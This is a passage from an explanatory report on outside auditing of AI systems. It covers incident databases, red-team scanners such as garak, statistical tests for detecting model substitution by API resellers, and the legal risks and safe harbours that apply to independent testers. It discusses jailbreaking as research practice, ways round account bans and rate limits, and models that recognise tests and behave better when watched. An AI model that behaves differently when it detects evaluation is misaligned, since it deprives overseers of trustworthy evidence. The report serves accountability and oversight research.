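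Trustible (2026), one such company, became the lead sponsor in January. It puts the database's incidents into its own software and promises to have no role in editorial decisions. McGregor offers sponsors "direct input into the development of the database". These are compatible if the input concerns software features, but a company that sells protection against AI failures has an interest in how many failures the database records.

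The database has had mixed success in achieving its original purpose. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, acknowledges that the database falls short of its mission. Most entries come from news and trade media, which seldom explain the technical cause of a failure. McGregor says that companies haven't shared their own records as he had hoped, partly because a written account of harm could become evidence in a lawsuit. Even so, researchers, journalists and standards bodies use the database, and its editors were still adding incidents in September 2026.

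Charlie Pownall started a similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, in June 2019. It began as a private professional project on AI's reputational risks, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, and later became a public-interest one. Pownall published the entries as a spreadsheet and at one time reserved some fields for paying members. By September 2024, the repository held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025).

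Researchers at several universities and Volkswagen worked with Pownall on *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024), which classifies harms using a large collection of incidents. But unlike the AI Incident Database, Pownall's repository doesn't seem to have gained an institution that supplies staff. *From Incidents to Insights* described both as actively maintained in 2025. It is unclear whether Pownall has kept updating the repository at the same rate in 2026.

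EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build open language models. To test their own models, its members wrote an evaluation harness, a program that runs many standard tests in a consistent way. In 2023 EleutherAI set up a nonprofit, and the company Hugging Face began using the harness to rank open models on a public leaderboard.

The leaderboard brought the harness many users and a public test. Hugging Face found that the harness and two other programs gave the same model different scores on supposedly the same benchmark, because they worded the questions and read the answers differently. Each program's results were reproducible, and only the comparison revealed the problem. How much developers depend on the harness in 2026 is harder to judge, partly because they now test many models as agents on long tasks, and the harness was built mainly for sets of questions.

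The scanner garak sends a model many attacks, called probes, and uses detectors to decide whether each reply shows a weakness. Its founder, Leon Derczynski, is a professor at ITU Copenhagen with more than 100 papers, so he was already an established researcher. The public code dates from May 2023. In August 2024 it was still under Derczynski's personal account, and the project's chat group had more than 300 members, according to DEF CON's *Garak*, the listing for a session at the hacking conference.

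Derczynski took a research post at NVIDIA, the chip company, and still leads garak there. By May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software, listed garak's code under NVIDIA's account. In *Garak*, Cankurt counted more than 50 probe modules and 28 types of detector in May 2026, and the latest version could also attack the tools that AI agents use. Users gained paid developers when garak moved to NVIDIA, but NVIDIA also makes AI models, so garak has a potential conflict of interest like Promptfoo's under OpenAI.

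Zach Stein-Perlman ran the AI Lab Watch scorecard without an institution behind him. When he launched it on 30 April 2024, he described it as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me" in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024). He rebuilt it in May 2025 with a site designed by Lightcone, which runs online platforms for people working on AI safety. According to a notice on the site, he stopped maintaining it as of September 2025 and might return or hand it to someone else.

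Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights largely judgement calls. Much of what the site offered was his judgement, so the site would be difficult to hand over.

### What the five have in common

All five founders could start without a company's permission. McGregor and Pownall used published reports, Stein-Perlman used public statements by AI companies, and the two software projects tested models that anyone could download or query. Each tool was free or mostly free and was useful to its maker or to a small group before the wider public noticed it. Early users don't seem to have waited for a formal audit.

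The three projects that gained paid staff or an organisation were also the most widely used, but this doesn't show that institutional support caused their success. The Partnership on AI joined the AI Incident Database early, but NVIDIA took over a scanner that already had a following, and EleutherAI's harness was nearly three years old when the leaderboard made it famous. Several founders also had professional reputations that an unknown builder would lack.

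A bigger problem is that these projects are on the list because people remember them. Other builders must have published free tools based on public information, and most of those tools probably attracted few users. If nearly all the failed tools share the features of the successful ones, those features explain very little about why a tool succeeds. Forgotten tools are especially hard to find in the OECD's catalogue, because it drops entries that nobody has updated for two years.

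A fair test would start with every tool that appeared in one year, such as 2023, including those with no users, and follow them for several years. Researchers could then compare the tools that found an early user or a second maintainer with those that didn't. Until someone does this, the five histories are weaker evidence of what usually happens than of what can happen.

### When one person holds the whole project

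Even a project with an organisation behind it may depend on one person. The AI Incident Database's contribution table credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 report contributions and 902 new incidents. The next named person, Khoa Lam, has 417 report contributions and 93 new incidents. The organisation has a board, sponsors and several engineers, but the site lists only Atherton and McGregor as incident editors. If Atherton left, the website would keep running, but new entries would slow sharply.

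A software project's "bus factor" is the number of people who would have to leave before it stalls. For most independent builders, that number is one. Aydogan maintains ten tools and has set up more than 85 automated workflows, which can catch a broken update but can't redesign a faulty signing system or answer a worried user. If Aydogan fell ill, all ten tools would lose their maintainer.

How quickly an abandoned tool becomes dangerous depends on what it does. An abandoned database of court rulings stays accurate about the rulings it contains, though it gradually becomes incomplete. A scorecard goes out of date whenever a company it covers changes its policy. Security software can become unsafe as soon as someone discovers a flaw, if nobody is maintaining it.

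A builder can reduce the harm without hiring anyone. The AI Incident Database publishes its editors' guide and lets anyone download the complete collection, so another group could continue the work. A builder can also give a trusted second person the right to publish updates and show the date when someone last checked each result. A builder who stops can say so prominently, as Stein-Perlman did.

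Written rules don't settle every case. McGregor says the database's editors are still refining their criteria for accepting incidents after eight years. The best way to pass on that judgement is to have two people do the work together for a while. If the builder of a database or scorecard won $40,000, a part-time second editor would probably help users more than a security audit. For a tool that signs evidence, the audit should probably come first, because both maintainers could miss a flaw for years.

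## What can an outsider check without the company's cooperation?

A builder with a sound tool still has to use it on a system that somebody else controls. If the company won't help, the builder has only the system's outputs and whatever the company or others have published. How much the builder can check with these depends on what the company claims.

| Claim | Example | Can outputs test it? | Can public documents test it? |
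|---|---|---|---|
| Which model the provider serves | "This is Llama 3.1 70B" | Often, if the tester has a trustworthy copy for comparison | Rarely, though some providers disclose that they compress models |
| How the system behaves | "It won't recommend drug doses" | Yes, for the kinds of prompt the tester tries | Partly, because companies publish results of their own tests |
| Which safeguards are on | "A filter blocks requests for malware" | Partly, because a refusal doesn't reveal what caused it | Sometimes, if a company's reports contradict its promises |
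| What happened internally | "Outside experts tested it before release" | No | Sometimes, if the experts publish too |
| What never happened | "We have never trained on customers' messages" | Only to disprove it, for example if the model repeats a private message | Only to disprove it |

Outsiders can usually disprove a claim much more easily than they can confirm it. For example, one recommended dose disproves the claim that a chatbot never recommends doses, but a chatbot that has refused a thousand times could still recommend one. Events inside a company are the hardest to check. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people familiar with the company told reporters that it often ran several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Outsiders could not have learned this by questioning ChatGPT.

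### Testing which model a provider serves

Developers usually reach AI models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. If a model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained files (the weights), many companies may sell API access to it. A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model or by quantizing the weights (rounding them to fewer digits). Serving a different or altered model from the one the provider claims to serve is called model substitution, and the customer sees only the text that comes back.

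Published weights make substitution testable, because an auditor can run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the provider's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test that later researchers have used as a starting point. It works as follows:

1. The auditor picks a set of prompts. One of theirs was 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
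2. The auditor runs the genuine model and collects about ten answers to each prompt. Several are necessary because models choose their words partly at random.
3. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider, with the same settings, and collects the same number of answers.
4. A program measures how far apart the two sets of answers are.
5. The auditor repeats the comparison many times with two sets that both come from the genuine model, to see how large the distance gets by chance.
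6. If the provider's distance is larger than nearly all of those, the auditor concludes that the provider's answers come from a different distribution.

The distance in step 4 is called the maximum mean discrepancy. To compute it, the program lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same character. Let *R* be the average count for pairs of reference answers, *S* the average for pairs of the provider's answers, and *C* the average for mixed pairs, with one answer from each. Apart from a scaling factor, the statistic is:

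distance = *R* + *S* − 2*C*

If the provider serves the genuine model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose instead that reference answers match each other in 9 positions on average, the provider's answers match each other in 12, and mixed pairs match in 8. The distance is then 9 + 12 − 16 = 5. If only four of 1,000 comparisons of the genuine model with itself give a distance of 5 or more, the auditor can be fairly sure that something differs.

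In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught quantized and watermarked models 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 endpoints (each is one provider's service for one model) at nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted an endpoint as genuine if it matched either the full-precision weights or a common half-precision version. Even so, 11 failed, some of them differing from the genuine model as much as an entirely different model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

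A failed test doesn't show why an endpoint differs from the genuine model. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, but in the paper's examples, their answers were less varied than the genuine model's. A provider could cause this by lowering the randomness setting without changing the weights. The researchers didn't show their results to any provider before publishing, so the paper contains no explanations from the companies. It discloses that one of its authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, one of the four providers with no failures. Anyone who doubts that result can rerun the test, since the code is public.

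### What defeats the test

Honest providers differ too. They choose their own randomness settings, penalise repetition to different degrees and add default instructions, usually without documenting any of it. An auditor who compares them all with one reference copy may accuse honest companies, but one who allows for every ordinary variation may miss real cheating, especially if the provider diverts only some requests to a cheaper model.

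*API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated a provider that answers one request in ten with a cheaper model. The auditor had 200 requests and used two older tests, adapted to tolerate ordinary variations in settings. One was the test by Gao and colleagues. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks each of the provider's answers among many answers from a genuine copy of the model. If the provider is genuine, its answers should be equally likely to land at any rank. Neither test ever detected the substitution.

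Their own test uses the genuine model to calculate how improbable each returned answer is. An unusual randomness setting makes the whole batch a little more or less improbable, so the test first finds the setting that best explains the batch. A substitute model tends to leave a few answers that are very improbable even after this adjustment. The test counts answers whose improbability is more than three standard deviations above the expected level, and flags the provider if there are more of them than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

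With 200 requests, at a cost of under 16 cents, this test caught the one-in-ten substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 real endpoints that the researchers assumed were honest, based on the providers' documentation and a short check of whether the endpoints applied the requested settings.

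The test did much worse when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, taken from the developer's own platform and used with ordinary customer settings. It caught none of the one-in-ten mixtures, even with 400 requests, and only 7% of the mixtures in which a quarter of the answers came from the substitute. An older release of the same model is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money without customers noticing.

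The number of requests an auditor needs follows from a formula in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026). Let *e* be the share of requests that the provider diverts, *q* the chance that a diverted answer gives itself away, and *d* the risk of missing the substitution that the auditor will accept. Then:

requests needed = ln(1/*d*) ÷ (*e* × *q*)

If the provider diverts 10% of requests and one diverted answer in five is recognisable, an auditor who accepts a 5% risk of missing the diversion needs to send 3.0 ÷ 0.02, or about 150, requests. If the provider diverts 1%, the auditor needs about 1,500. The paper also found that *q*, the share of diverted answers that are recognisable, depends on the model and the question, so a question that exposes one quantized model may be useless against another.

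A provider can also recognise an auditor's known test prompts, send them to the genuine model and keep cheating everyone else. Auditors can make this harder by using prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, as *API-TAIL* did by drawing on real conversations, code and mathematics.

### Models with no reference copy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, so an outsider can't run a genuine copy. Someone checking a reseller can use the developer's own API as the reference instead.

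Many people buy access through relays, services that pass requests on to other companies' models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) devised a cheap test of whether a relay serves the model it advertises. When a language model is asked to pick a number, letter or colour at random, it gives some answers more often than others, and the most frequent answers differ between models. The auditor asks the official API and the relay five such questions many times and compares how often each answer appears.

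Miao and colleagues tested 16 models in all 240 possible pairings of claimed and substitute model, and report high detection rates with 250 requests to the relay. For the four models they priced, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) also identifies models from the distribution of their one-word answers, so the approach doesn't seem to depend on one team's choice of questions.

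For some models, though, even minor changes to the settings made the same model fail the test. A hidden instruction, a search tool or a different model can shift the answers, and the test doesn't show which one did.

Some resellers have failed this sort of comparison. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to eight model configurations from three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from OpenAI's on questions in mathematics and science. The paper warns that passing the test wouldn't prove a service faithful, because the test covers only the answers collected.

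None of this checks the developer. If OpenAI quietly replaced a model for everyone, an honest relay would change at the same time and still match the official service. An outsider can only compare the official service with how it behaved earlier.

### Detecting silent changes

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the test by Gao and colleagues every hour on one endpoint would cost about $146 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, compared with 14 cents for the paper's own method. It also mentions DailyBench, an earlier project that ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

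Their method uses log probabilities. Before writing each word or word fragment, a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The monitor sends the single letter "x" every hour and asks for one fragment in reply. It averages each candidate's log probability over 24 requests, does the same for the next 24, and then averages the absolute differences between the two sets. Log probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers recorded a change only if the difference was both large and far outside that endpoint's usual range.

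A study that monitored 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months found 37 suspected changes, affecting 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. The study found none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

When the researchers asked about suspected changes from earlier in 2025, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, some of the 37 suspected changes may be false alarms, and others may be harmless. One appeared to be a superficial change in how the provider split text into word fragments.

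The method also depends on features that providers can withdraw. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, requests for a single fragment from the GPT-4.1 models stopped working through OpenRouter because OpenAI had set a minimum of 16, though OpenAI's own API still accepted them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that works without log probabilities, using only ordinary outputs. It finds prompts to which the model gives two replies almost equally often, so that a tiny change to the model visibly shifts how often each appears. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that needs only ordinary outputs.

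A deployed system can also change while its model stays the same. In 2025, altered instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok reached users of the social network X in three incidents, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A monitor on xAI's API would probably have missed them, because the altered instructions were in the version on X. Outsiders therefore have to test the product itself to learn what the public sees.

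### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a company says that its customer-service chatbot never reveals one customer's details to another. A tester tries 300 times to make it do so, and it never does. This limits how often the failure can be happening, but doesn't prove that it never happens.

If *p* is the true failure rate per attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* = 0.0099, or just under 1%, and it is smaller at any higher rate. So a tester who sees no failures in 300 attempts can report, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%.

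Dividing three by the number of clean attempts quickly gives the same answer. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts without one. A single failure in 300 attempts raises the limit to about 1.6% and disproves the company's claim.

A 1% limit on failures may be less reassuring than it looks, because a chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a day could fail in 900 of them and still be under the limit.

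The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester wrote 30 prompts and sent each ten times, and the chatbot's response depended only on the prompt, only 30 would count as independent attempts, and the limit would be 9.5%.

### When tests differ from real use

The 1% figure applies only to prompts like the ones the tester used. Suppose the tester wrote all 300 in English, but a fifth of the chatbot's real conversations are in Spanish and it fails in 10% of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 2%, twice the supposed limit. Testers can draw prompts from public collections of real conversations, but only the company knows what its customers ask. The figure also doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed, because attackers search for the rare prompt that works and then use it repeatedly.

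Evaluators with far more resources have the same trouble. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

The system may also behave differently because it's being tested. The operator's software might recognise the tester's account, or the model might infer from the prompt that the situation is artificial. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching.

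Suppose the chatbot always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. Then only about 30 of the 300 clean attempts are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the limit is back to roughly 10%. If it recognises every test, the 300 attempts provide no evidence of how it treats customers. The tester usually can't know how many tests it recognised.

These problems weaken test results but don't make them worthless. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluations are still among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen thinks there is now strong evidence that current systems aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal.

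An outsider has some advantages over an invited evaluator. Someone using an ordinary account sees the product that customers see and can take as long as they like. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra before its release. Under the standard SecureBio follows, at least 20 are often necessary. But an outsider can start only after the release, and some kinds of testing break the company's terms of use and carry legal risks.

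### Scoring companies against their own promises

Companies also make promises about things that outputs can't reveal, such as how they protect model weights from theft. An outsider can compare these promises with what the companies have published. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for eight commitments that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024.

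The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. One is whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. A company got a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator describes.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and gave a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. This is only moderate agreement, since two people awarding points at random about half the time would agree on roughly half. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments, such as one simply to protect children.

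The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13%. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%, but many got those points automatically because they don't make image or audio models. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report faults.

The lowest average score, for protecting model weights, is 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its results. The difference comes from one company, Palantir, which has a score of zero in the introduction and 100% in the detailed scores. Readers can find this inconsistency because the paper publishes every individual score, which is a good reason for someone scoring companies alone to do the same.

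A company can score zero on a promise it kept, because it may have done the work without publishing anything about it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and they can have good security reasons for not describing how they guard their weights. The scores also rely on companies' own accounts, so a point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

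Some companies had published accounts of how they met the commitments, and the researchers sometimes disagreed with these accounts. Meta counted its public releases about its models as sharing information, but the researchers wanted to see sharing beyond what is public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, but didn't say that it covers its AI systems. Anthropic has a web page that matches each of its commitments to what it has done. The researchers recommend that other companies copy this, but note that the page doesn't show that Anthropic met their standard.

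### What companies say when they answer

The Future of Life Institute tries to fill gaps in companies' public disclosures by surveying them. For its 2026 index, it sent nine companies 35 questions. Five replied, and all five ranked above the four that didn't.

This doesn't show that the silent companies have worse practices. The reviewers graded companies partly on whether they replied, and a reply also gave them more evidence to credit. The institute says it's hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

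Year-to-year changes in scores are also hard to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much AI developers disclose, reported that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40. The index had added indicators and companies since the previous edition, so some of the drop may come from those changes.

Reading a single promise closely can accomplish more than a broad scorecard. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation mattered because, as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, California has since January required large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, with possible fines in the millions of dollars.

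OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high". Using only public information, the Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are required only when a model has high hacking ability and can also work independently for long periods, which it said this model couldn't do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

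Outsiders could judge the dispute over wording, but not whether the model lacked that independence. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this and had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. The office of the California Attorney General, which enforces the law, would not say whether it was investigating.

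## What legal risks do outside testers run, and what protection do they have?

Reading what a company publishes carries little legal risk, but testing its product carries more because the tester usually has to open an account and accept the company's terms of service. These include a usage policy that lists what customers must not do, and many useful tests involve doing those things, such as asking a chatbot for malware to see whether it will write it.

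*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the research that uncovers safety flaws. The prohibited research included jailbreaking, which means writing prompts to get a model past its safeguards. The companies aim these rules at criminals, but they can also close the account of a researcher who breaks them or take the researcher to court.

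### Losing the account

A closed account is by far the more likely penalty. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but one case is public. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author of their paper, had reported with the scientist Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Researchers can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and opening a new account is hard if the company also blocks their credit card and email address.

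These accounts come from the researchers' own circle, so they don't show how often testing leads to a ban. The paper also describes OpenAI's enforcement at the time as often lax.

Some recent bans look like mistakes. In October 2026 OpenAI disabled the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "cyber abuse". According to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, the researcher had been taking control of a Samsung television to see what data it collected, and denied using OpenAI's tools to find or exploit vulnerabilities. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reported that an OpenAI engineer called such blocks largely accidental and said a fix was under way.

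A doctoral student in Hong Kong made a similar complaint about Anthropic. The student says that Anthropic ended sessions and forced a switch to an older version of Claude in response to the student using Claude to run a pipeline that prepared training data for another model. Anthropic had not commented when the Russian article *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения* (2026) appeared, so the cause is uncertain. If the student is right, the same could happen to a builder who uses Claude to help train a small monitoring model.

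Being well known probably helps someone get a suspended account back. Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, who created the popular agent platform OpenClaw and works for OpenAI, and reinstated him a few hours after he posted about it, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. An unknown tester has to rely on the appeal form. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they examined. Anthropic, which had none then, has one now, but the big companies publish no common deadline for answering appeals. Opening a new account to get around a ban can break the rules again and damage the appeal. Google can also extend a Gemini restriction to the whole Google account, which may hold an independent tester's project email and files.

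Companies have difficulty telling researchers from attackers. In 2026 Anthropic blocked several biologists without knowing whether they meant any harm. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the deciding factor was that they had combined sensitive work with attempts to hide their location and purpose. Outside testers may have an honest reason to hide their purpose, because a system that detects a test may behave better than usual. The steps that make a test realistic can therefore make the tester look like an attacker.

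### Lawsuits and criminal law

A company could also sue for breach of contract, since the tester agreed to its terms. The known cases against outside researchers come mainly from social media. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform, partly for breach of contract. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year, and X appealed. Facebook banned the developer Louis Barclay for life and sent him a cease-and-desist letter over a tool that helped people use Facebook less. Few people working alone could afford to fight even a weak lawsuit, so a letter is often enough to stop them. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear of a lawsuit.

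The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, lets a company sue anyone who enters a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they have. Sending strange prompts from a valid account doesn't fit that description well. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Act by misusing information they are entitled to access, though it left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off-limits. The closest thing to a hacking claim over AI testing came in 2024, when OpenAI defended itself against the New York Times's copyright suit by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence. OpenAI didn't sue the newspaper for hacking.

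Copyright law adds another possible claim. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to get around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked for an exemption for work on AI trustworthiness, and the US Justice Department supported one. The Copyright Office recommended refusing it, but its reasons were good news for testers. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), it concluded that three common practices don't appear to break section 1201 at all:

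- opening a new account with valid details after a ban
- working around limits on how fast a user can send requests
- writing jailbreak prompts

The Office reasoned that a jailbreak prompt doesn't disable a lock, because it goes through the same filters as any other prompt. It added that its finding on new accounts was "not an approval of this conduct". It also found that the companies' control of their own services holds researchers back, and that an exemption wouldn't change this.

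Other techniques remain risky. Breaking encryption to study bias, for example, probably still violates section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The U.S. Copyright Office reconsiders exemptions every three years, and its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) describes the current round. The Office stopped accepting petitions in August 2026 and has sorted the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Requests outside those classes will have to wait for the following round.

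Testers can also commit a crime, whatever their motives. For example, if an image generator produces sexual images of children, possessing them may be illegal. A company's promise not to sue over such a test doesn't prevent prosecution. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to set clear rules for this kind of testing.

### Why security researchers have more cover

People who look for security holes in software once faced similar threats. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people under the anti-hacking law for good-faith security research. Section 1201 has an exemption for such research, and the Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing it until 2030. Many companies publish a safe harbour, a promise not to punish or sue people who test a system in good faith under stated rules.

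This protection covers AI research only where it concerns security. The Justice Department's policy protects people looking for ways to break into a system, not people measuring whether a hiring chatbot favours men or counting the medical facts a chatbot invents. Companies also remain free to sue, and IBM (2025) limits its own safe harbour to security flaws and vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's disclosure policy has the same focus. As quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, it protects testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and only the steps "minimally required" to show that one exists. These terms suit a report of a leaked password better than a study of how often a chatbot gives racist answers, which might need thousands of prompts. Anthropic supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities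 they discover" but asks to coordinate the timing.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults, are the easiest programmes to join without an institutional affiliation. OpenAI openly invites reports of security flaws and runs its bounty through Bugcrowd, while Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through another platform, HackerOne. Google's programme accepts reports on three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

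Access programmes give testers more freedom but are more selective. OpenAI's Red Teaming Network takes applications from individual experts, including those working alone. OpenAI chooses the members and commissions the work, which for some is as little as five to ten hours a year. It also has a separate programme for research on safety and misuse. Longpre and colleagues reported that, at companies with such programmes in 2024, connections seemed to help applicants and some applicants never got a reply. After reading a draft of their paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", but the word "academic" leaves it unclear whether researchers without a university affiliation are covered.

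### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour. The company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy, and would treat their work as authorised under the anti-hacking law. It would also waive any terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith.

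The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, covers researchers' accounts. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers. It would also offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had closed wrongly. It couldn't restrict research on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests.

In return, researchers would have to stay within the stated scope, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Protection would depend on how researchers behaved, so one with no institution would have the same claim to it as a professor. The company also couldn't be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

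The paper also suggests letting universities, government bodies and nonprofits approve legitimate researchers in advance, which would suit independents less well than the rest of the plan. Each organisation would answer for any misuse by the people it approved, so it would have little reason to approve a stranger. Independents would again need someone to vouch for them, as they do at arXiv. The paper's other option, a fair appeal after a suspension, would serve them better.

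In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also backed the idea. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that companies needn't wait for a law, because they could use their websites to give explicit permission to test and promise not to retaliate.

### Objections and what has changed

Many company lawyers see only risk in making a promise that no law requires. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that several companies said they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them. The researchers therefore asked Congress to include AI services in a proposed safe harbour for social media research.

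Another objection is that more testing creates more danger. Klyman and colleagues reply that hostile governments will look for the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules. This reply is persuasive for most flaws but weaker for a jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen, since publishing it even after 90 days could do harm if the company hasn't fixed it. A safe harbour could require longer secrecy in such cases without dropping protection for the rest.

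The biologists' case is harder because a court can judge conduct afterwards, but an automated filter has to decide within seconds whether to block an account. A technical safe harbour can't prevent every wrongful ban, so much of its value would depend on how quickly the company reversed the mistakes.

HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, launched in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026), is the closest thing to the legal half of the proposal. Customers who adopt it agree not to take legal action against good-faith testers, to lift some restrictive terms, and to support testers whom others sue over authorised research. The safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls. None of the published commitments protects a tester's account, which is what a tester is most likely to lose.

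Adoption is voluntary, and the launch announcement named no adopters among AI developers. It listed Anthropic only as a HackerOne customer. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment.

Invited evaluators are in a stronger position. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbour into each evaluation agreement, though negotiating one adds cost and it protects only people who have an agreement. Someone who tests without an invitation can avoid the terms of a hosted service by running an open-weight model on their own hardware. Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so much independent research used Meta's Llama models. But the results apply only to the model, not to the products built on it.

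### Reporting a flaw

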